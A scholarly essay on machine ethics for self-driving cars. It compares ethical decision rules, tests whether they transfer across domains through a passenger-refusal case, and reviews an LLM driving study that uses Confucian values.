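In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) prefer to offer a choice of decision rules, which they call profiles. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Designers adjust this claim by a weight called a valence. One profile protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passenger at severe risk. Other profiles borrow from Rawls and Mill. The choice of profile is supposed to follow what the public finds acceptable, and people can revise it over time.

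Somebody still has to choose a profile, and that is an ethical decision. Public acceptance does not justify the choice by itself, because people sometimes accept things that are wrong. Evans and colleagues warn against turning valences into a measure of popularity, but they mention age group and gender as possible criteria, and EU law excludes personal characteristics of this kind.

| Position | One basic value | One complete ranking | One justification |
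|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| Ross | No | Case by case, with no formula | No, the basic duties are self-evident |
| GenEth's driving principle | No | No, it allows cycles | No, only ethicists' verdicts |
| Sunstein | No | Only for settled cases | No, people keep their own |
| Beauchamp | No | Only as far as people specify it | No, common morality and coherence |
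| Casuistry | No | Only near settled cases | No, only precedents |
| Gert | No, several moral rules | No, some cases stay controversial | Yes, what people would publicly allow |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Not if every option fails | Yes, reasons are the same for everyone |
| Particularism | No | No general one | No |
| Traffic law as a contract | No | Partly | Needs one but leaves it open |
| Expected moral value | No | Yes, given a common scale | Yes, a view about acting under uncertainty |
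| Evans and colleagues | No | One for each profile | No, public acceptance |

Only utilitarianism in this table relies on one basic value, and a car can have a complete ranking without one. Engineers can put the rules in a strict order or agree on exchange rates between them, and the software will always have a best path or a tie. The need to justify the ranking is a stronger argument for a single theory. If a car injures someone because of how its maker ranked the rules, the victim is entitled to a better reason than an ethicist's preference. The maker could say that the ranking gives the same weight to everyone's safety, including the passenger's, which people can accept without sharing a moral theory.

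## Whether driving rules carry over to other domains

Engineers may want to extend a driving rule to a new case on the same roads, to another country, or to another kind of machine. A new case on the same roads is the easiest because the features stay the same. GenEth's principle can compare any two actions that an ethicist scores on its five features, and adding one more verdict will often correct a wrong answer. In another country the features are mostly the same, but the limits and priorities differ. Another kind of machine may need different features altogether, since features such as lane keeping don't apply to a robot that hands out pills.

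### One rulebook for several countries

Censi and colleagues suggest an "international rulebook" of rules that hold everywhere, so that each region doesn't have to start from scratch. A region can add its own rules or rank rules that the shared version leaves unranked.

Many local differences can be handled by changing a setting. The rule against driving on the wrong side of the road is the same in London and Boston, and the software only has to be set for the correct side. Local customs are harder to handle. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turning left sets off as the light turns green, ahead of oncoming cars that have the right of way. An automated car in Boston has to allow for this, but it doesn't need a rule to do the same.

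Local rules mainly cause trouble when they have to outrank shared ones. In the earlier example of an obstacle in the lane, path *a*, straight on, comes last because the rulebook puts blockage at the top. Now suppose the obstacle is an American school bus letting children off, so the car has to take path *a* and wait behind it. If engineers add a school bus rule at the bottom of the rulebook, where it can't change existing preferences, it only breaks ties and the car drives past the bus. They have to put the rule above blockage, and then the theorem about safe changes no longer guarantees that the old preferences will hold.

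A new rule can change the comparison between two paths only if it gives them different scores. A school bus rule gives every path a score of zero when no school bus is around, so engineers have to recheck only the scenes with a school bus and those in which the software might wrongly detect one. A local rule about something common, such as cyclists, would require far more rechecking.

Adding lower-ranked rules doesn't help when countries disagree about the top rule. Suppose the shared rulebook measures harm by adding up the energy transferred to human bodies. A country that adopts the German commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another can't fix this with lower rules, because they only choose between paths that tie on harm. It has to replace the metric, and its top rule then has little in common with the shared one beyond the words "protect people".

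### What GenEth learned outside driving

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth for medication reminders, refusals of treatment, and search and rescue, as well as for driving. In their 2015 paper, they describe the prima facie duty approach as adaptable to many domains. The method stayed the same across these domains, but GenEth learned a separate principle for each.

Hooker and Kim reproduce one of the medication cases. A doctor has prescribed a medicine that will make the patient a little more comfortable if she takes it on time, but she doesn't want to take it. The robot can either notify the overseer, who is responsible for her care, or not. Notifying scores 0 on harm, 1 on benefit and −2 on autonomy, while not notifying scores 0, −1 and 2. The Andersons, relying on the work of the biomedical ethicists Buchanan and Brock, conclude that the robot should not notify the overseer.

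| Domain | Choice | Duties | Outcome when harm or benefit conflicts with autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminding | Notify the overseer or not | Harm, benefit, autonomy | In the case above, autonomy outweighs a small benefit |
| Treatment | Challenge a refusal or accept it | Harm, benefit, autonomy | Challenge it only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do any harm or lose a large benefit |
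| Driving | Take control or leave the driver alone | Collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm | Preventing harm justifies taking control, whatever the loss of autonomy |

Harm and autonomy appear in all three rows, so missing features are not the only obstacle to carrying a principle over to another domain. In medicine, a fully autonomous refusal stands however much harm follows, whereas in driving the car prevents harm however much autonomy is lost.

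The scores don't carry over either. Respect for autonomy scores 2 in the medication case but never more than 1 in driving. Even within driving, saving the pedestrian in case 6 scores 1 on harm, while saving the driver from the crash in the hay bale case scores 2, although hitting a pedestrian is surely no less serious. An ethicist picks a scale just wide enough to separate the cases at hand. Engineers who put medical and driving clauses into one program would be comparing numbers from different scales.

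Domains also differ in how much time a system has to act. A car about to hit someone has no time for a second reminder, but a robot reminding a patient to take medicine may have hours to ask again. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes what an overseer tells EthEl, the Andersons' medication system: when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that could result from not taking it, and how many hours it would take to reach that level of harm. The robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) can give a follow-up reminder that leaves the resident free to choose.

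The Andersons also worked on a principle for Nao, a small humanoid robot, to follow when caring for elderly people. The robot's duties included honouring commitments, staying ready for use, and not leaving a patient alone or motionless for too long. Only two of its seven duties, those on harm and autonomy, have counterparts among the five for driving. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes more generally that people who want to trust machines in several domains have to work out what ethical behaviour means in each.

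Even a very general ranking can fail to carry over between domains. The 2020 survey describes a system whose priorities are, in order, to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. The first two priorities would suit a car well enough. But a car that ranked avoiding damage to itself above avoiding damage to property would drive across someone's flower bed to keep a pothole from damaging its wheel.

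### A patient who tells the car to turn back

A woman with chest pain is on her way to hospital in a self-driving taxi. Halfway there, she tells the car to take her home. She is competent, knows she may be having a heart attack, and has decided against treatment.

Her refusal is acceptable under the treatment principle because it is fully autonomous. This broadly matches American law. According to the casebook *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies*, competent patients in the United States may refuse most treatment, even for frivolous reasons.

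The driving principle gives the opposite answer. Continuing to the hospital scores (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) on collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, and turning back scores (0, 0, 1, 0, −1). The differentials in favour of continuing are therefore (0, 0, −2, 0, 2). Continuing satisfies the harm clause, while turning back satisfies no clause. Case 6 has the same differentials, so the principle does not distinguish a woman who refuses treatment from a pedestrian whom the driver has not noticed and is about to run over.

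How far the two principles disagree depends on how much imminent harm the refusal would do:

| Harm from turning back | Driving principle | Treatment principle |
|---|---|---|
| None imminent | Turn back | Turn back |
| One point worse | Accepts either | Turn back |
| Two or more points worse | Continue | Turn back |

Combining the two principles doesn't settle what the car should do in a serious case, so some other basis is needed for choosing between them. If the car may take any action that satisfies either principle, both actions are allowed, and if an action must satisfy both principles, neither is allowed.

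One possible reason to drive on despite a patient's refusal is that she may not be competent to refuse. The treatment principle protects only a fully autonomous refusal, which is hard to establish through a microphone in a taxi. The patient may be confused or in too much pain to think. She also needs to know what is likely to happen without treatment, so the car could first connect her to a nurse or doctor. But even if the doctor finds that her refusal is not fully autonomous, the treatment principle calls only for a healthcare worker to try again to change her mind. It does not permit anyone to lock the doors and drive on. Each principle treats its intervention as the more intrusive of two options, but taking control of a car is very different from challenging a decision.

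Competence also explains most of the hay bale case, in which the car takes control to save a lone driver from injury. He starts to brake because he wants to avoid a crash, and presumably doesn't realise that the vehicle behind will run into him. He hasn't refused anything, and the car helps him do what he was trying to do. The case is therefore a weak precedent for overruling a patient who knows the danger and accepts it.

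Risk to others is another possible premise. The hay bale case is less clear on this than it looks, because the people in the vehicle behind could also be hurt. If the patient were driving, she might lose consciousness and hit someone, which would be a good reason to take over the driving. In a self-driving taxi, other road users are about equally safe whichever way she goes, so the reason for overruling a driver at 180 km/h does not apply, and the decision is a passenger's about her own body.

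An ethicist could teach GenEth the difference, but only with several changes. Autonomy would need a wider scale, with 2 reserved for a deliberate and informed decision, and harm to the person deciding would need to be a separate feature from harm to others. Preventing harm to that person would justify an intervention only if the autonomy differential were at least −3. A new clause would favour respecting a decision if doing so had an autonomy differential of at least 3 and was at most one point worse on harm to others. Turning back would then pass, and continuing to the hospital would fail because its autonomy differential is −4.

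Yet the same clause would protect the man driving at 180 km/h, because he also knows what he is doing and the Andersons' scores for speeding put no harm on either side, since no particular person is in imminent danger. The new clause therefore needs minimums for speed, lane and collision as well. In a principle about patients, autonomy can simply mean a claim over one's own life, but on a road, respect for autonomy has to stop where other people's protection begins, and the clauses must specify that limit.

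Hooker and Kim's autonomy test allows for consent given in advance, which could also settle some cases. A woman with diabetes who gets confused when her blood sugar drops might tell the taxi company beforehand to take her to hospital when this happens, even if she objects. Advance consent does not settle the case of the patient with chest pain, who has given none.

The taxi should turn back, because the patient's competence has been established and nobody else is at risk. It is already carrying her and has to choose where to drive, though the Andersons might prefer that no machine faced this choice. Treatment was the most contested domain in their test, and they thought a system was less likely to operate there because it is so sensitive.

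### From general values to driving

A designer can also work in the opposite direction, deriving driving rules from general values. The 2020 survey describes Turilli's two-step method, which translates ethical principles into requirements and then requirements into protocols. "Respect autonomy" might become the requirement that a passenger can end a trip, and then a protocol by which the car confirms the request and stops at the next safe place.

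*Principles2Plan* (2025) uses a language model for much of this translation. A user supplies a planning problem and some high-level principles, and the model proposes rules, each labelled with ethical features such as dishonesty. The user corrects and ranks the rules, checks the code generated from them, and sees the resulting plan beside one made without ethical rules. The examples cover autonomous vehicles, elderly care, and firefighting and rescue. The general principles can stay the same across all three domains, but someone who knows the domain still has to review and rank a new set of rules.

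Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, also let the model do the driving. They had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, which gave 40 candidates. They then reduced these by hand to ten values: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness. A team member with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy made the final check.

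Because these words don't specify when a car should change lanes, the team collected more than 3,000 traffic scenes from a simulator and removed near-duplicates. For each remaining scene, the model picked the relevant values, wrote out its reasoning and chose an action. People then revised or rejected the results, which left 135 cases. During driving, the software finds the three stored cases most like the current scene by comparing where the surrounding vehicles are now and where they will be in one second. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads those cases and picks one of five actions: change lanes left, change lanes right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

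A run counted as a success if the car completed 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. The table gives the percentage of the 200 runs in each setting that succeeded.

| Version | Four lanes, lightest traffic | Five lanes, denser | Five lanes, densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with values | 93 | 86 | 72 |
| Ten values in the instructions, no cases | 92 | 82 | 69.5 |
| Cases without values | 85.5 | 77 | 67 |
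| Cases without values, plus orders to drive cautiously | 93 | 76 | 55 |
| No retrieved cases | 84 | 70 | 57 |
| Best competing system | 85 | 63.5 | 47 |

Bi and colleagues emphasise their system's lead over competing systems, which reaches 25 percentage points in the densest traffic. Much of that lead does not come from Confucian values, since their system beat the competitors in both five-lane settings even without any retrieved cases. Comparing cases with and without values is fairer. Across the three settings, the car completed 502 of 600 runs using cases with values and 459 of 600 using cases without them. That difference is probably not due to chance, though the difference in the densest traffic alone (144 against 134) could be. If people corrected only the cases with values, some of the gain may also come from the corrections.

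The values did more than make the car cautious. Ordinary instructions to be cautious worked as well as the values in light traffic but much worse in dense traffic, where a car that rarely changes lanes can get stuck in a bad position. The cautious car was also far slower, scoring about 6 out of 10 for keeping up with surrounding traffic, compared with more than 8 for the car with values and about 9 for the car with cases alone.

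Surprisingly, just listing the ten values in the instructions achieved nearly the full gain in safety, though the car drove more slowly than with the cases. General values seem to carry over to driving here, presumably because the language model learned from its training text what moderation or empathy looks like in traffic. If so, the translation from values to driving that GenEth's ethicist does openly happens inside the model, where nobody can check it clause by clause.

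The experiment does not show that the values have to be Confucian. Moderation, empathy and adaptability would appear on almost anyone's list of values, and Bi and colleagues did not test ten values from another tradition or ten tips from a driving instructor. They measured success by whether the car avoided collisions with other vehicles, which is a good outcome under every moral theory. A harder test would use situations where followers of different traditions might disagree, such as how long to keep a queue waiting for one slow cyclist.

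The system is also far from ready for real roads. In the densest traffic, it failed to complete 30 seconds of driving in 28% of runs. It takes about 20 seconds on average to make a decision, and a car at 90 km/h travels about 500 metres in that time.

### Norms that come with a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than simply follow the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. They also argue that everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those standards.

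Basing rules on roles suits vehicles well, because traffic law already works partly by role. An ambulance on duty may do things that a taxi may not. A role also narrows which features matter. A taxi's job is to take passengers where they want to go, so the woman with chest pain can change her destination as she could with a human driver, and the car's remaining duty is to offer to call for help. An ambulance crew would first have to make sure that she understood the risk, but would still have to respect a competent refusal, while a prison van would not turn back at its passenger's request.

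Roles give less guidance when a machine shifts from one to another. If the woman loses consciousness before saying anything about turning back, the taxi takes on part of an ambulance's role without a crew or medical equipment. Whoever writes the norms for taxis has to foresee this and specify what the car should do, which might be to drive to the nearest hospital or to stop and meet an ambulance on the way.

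A role can also have bad norms, and Annoni's suspicion of professions that write their own codes applies here. Pedestrians and cyclists have a stake in what a private car is for, even though they never ride in it, and they would have little reason to accept a standard they had no part in setting.
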